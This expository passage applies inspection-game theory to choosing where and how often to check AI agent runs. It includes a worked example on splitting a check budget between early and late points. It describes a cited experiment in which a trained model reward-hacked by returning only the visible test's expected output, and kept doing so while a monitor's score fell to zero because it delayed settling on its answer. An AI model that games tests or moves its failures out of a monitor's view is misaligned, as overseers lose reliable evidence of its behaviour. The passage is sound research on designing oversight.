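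Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of about a million actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. Reviewing only those would mean about one review for every 125 actions. However, Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and it considered each one in isolation. A series of actions that each look reversible could still add up to permanent harm.

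An undo command alone doesn't make an action safe to leave unchecked. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a system also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified way of doing so, and protection for any later work. It must also rule out irreversible effects elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, for example, that reverting a local file does not retract a software release. It recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that would be harder to repair.

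### If failures respond to the checks

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking a rule. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing and environmental monitoring.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspectors on public transport as an example. Passengers could ride without paying if inspectors never came, but if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines, so neither side has a fixed choice that is always best. In equilibrium, inspectors check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they check 5% of passengers. The expected fine is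 then €3, so a passenger gains nothing on average by not paying.

The checks have to be unpredictable for this to work. Avenhaus reports that fines covered only about half the cost of Munich's inspectors, partly because regular fare dodgers recognised and avoided them.

Avenhaus also considers when to inspect if harm grows with the time a violation goes undetected. An inspector makes one visit during the year and a thorough inspection at the end. If the other party can see the visit, it can start violating the rules right afterwards, so the inspector should visit at mid-year, which leaves a violation undetected for half a year. If the visit is hidden, the inspector should choose a random time in the first 63% of the year, which lowers the expected time to detection to 37% of a year. These figures come from Avenhaus's formulas for error-free inspections. This suggests that developers should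 prevent agents from seeing whether a check has already taken place.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies how to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, a single inspection should be equally likely in every period. An even spread works in this model because the gain from a violation doesn't depend on when it happens. If early failures do more harm than late ones, as they may in an agent's run, an even spread is no longer best.

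### Why no intent is needed

Checks can change where a model fails even if the model, unlike a fare dodger avoiding inspectors, doesn't know they exist. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies inspection games to language models, using "incentivizes" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. If training penalises failures that an early check catches, those failures become rarer, while failures after the checked point keep their reward. The share of late failures can therefore rise.

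Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found evidence of such a shift. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write programs that passed one visible test, then ran hidden tests to check whether the programs worked. The model could cheat by writing a program that only returned the visible test's expected output. After training without a monitor, 98% of its programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and the model had typically settled on its program at the start of its reasoning.

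Zhou and Tao then penalised the model for settling early. They measured early settling with forced answers, as Shen and colleagues did for maths problems. The median score for early settling was zero at the end of all six training runs. But in three of the runs, 88% to 94% of the programs still passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, compared with 9% to 16% in the other three. In the runs with the higher rates, the model wrote generic planning text first and settled on its program later.

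The low scores are partly a product of the penalty, which always favoured outputs that settled later than others in the same group. The experiment also used only one model and three runs for each of two versions of the penalty. Still, the score was the same whether cheating was modest or near-total, and only the hidden tests showed the difference. Developers who train against an early check therefore need a separate measure of the finished output that is not used in training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also recommends random audits in addition to audits triggered by warning signs, so that agents do not learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

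Overseers can respond to incentives too. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an auditor earns a reward for catching errors but pays for each audit. Larger penalties for errors lower the equilibrium rate of audits but not the rate of errors, which depends on the auditor's own rewards. Something similar could happen with a review team that loses funding whenever it finds few problems.

### Dividing one check between two points

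Suppose a developer can afford one check per run and can place it early or late. The check catches 80% of failures at the point it covers and none at the other. An early failure does harm 1 and a late one does harm 0.5. Let x be the share of runs, chosen at random, that get the early check. For a run that would otherwise fail, the expected harm is:

- 1 − 0.8x if the failure comes early;
- 0.5 × (1 − 0.8(1 − x)), or 0.1 + 0.4x, if it comes late.

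If failures can move, the developer has to plan for the larger of the two:

| Runs checked early | Harm if failures come early | Harm if failures come late | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

As x rises, the harm from early failures falls and the harm from late ones grows, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

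1 − 0.8x = 0.1 + 0.4x, which gives x = 0.9/1.2 = 0.75

An uneven split therefore works better than checking only early, which leaves every late failure unchecked, or dividing checks evenly, which uses too many of them on the less harmful failures.

The choice of which point to check has to be unpredictable in each run. If failures always came at the point left unchecked in that run, three quarters of them would do harm 0.5 and one quarter would do harm 1. The average would be 0.625, which is worse than checking early every time.

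Records of past failures can mislead a developer who is deciding where to put checks. In this game's equilibrium, two thirds of failures come late, even though three quarters of the checks are early. A developer who responded by moving every check to the late point would raise the worst case to 1. This pattern depends on the model. In an arms-control model that Avenhaus describes, both violations and inspections concentrate where violators gain the most.

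Suppose early checks catch only 50% of failures. The equation becomes 1 − 0.5x = 0.1 + 0.4x, so x = 1. The whole budget goes to early checks, and the worst case rises to 0.5. With fixed failures, the same loss of accuracy moved every check to the late point, because early checks no longer prevented the most harm. If failures can move, the developer needs more early checks to compensate for their lower accuracy, because otherwise the more harmful early failures will become the worst case.

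### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the developer knows how much harm each failure does. If late failures turn out as harmful as early ones, checking early 75% of the time leaves a worst case of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an even split. A very uneven split is therefore risky for a developer who is unsure of the harms.

The example also assumes that failures may move to wherever they do the most harm. Training against checks would more plausibly move them to wherever the checks catch fewer of them. With 80% accuracy at both points, checking early in slightly more than half of the runs would then push failures late, where their expected harm would be only about 0.3. But if the failures stayed early, the expected harm would be nearly 0.6. Checking early in 75% of the runs gives 0.4 in both cases. The example also ignores deterrence, the possibility that checks reduce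 the total number of failures as well as move them.

Real systems can check a run more than once, as in the cascades described earlier, but false alarms then add up. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method for scoring every action while limiting the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run. With several checks, the best split of the budget would also depend on how often they miss the same failures.

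Finally, in the example both points are known, but the critical window may come at a different place in each run. If an early check that normally catches 80% of failures covers the right moment only half the time, it catches 40%, and the worst case is 0.6 even with every check placed early.

Developers could avoid some of this loss by checking when certain events occur, such as the agent opening an answer key, instead of at fixed steps. An agent cannot avoid such a check by delaying the action, but it might achieve the same result through an action that does not trigger the check. Random checks on the remaining steps could reveal these alternative actions.
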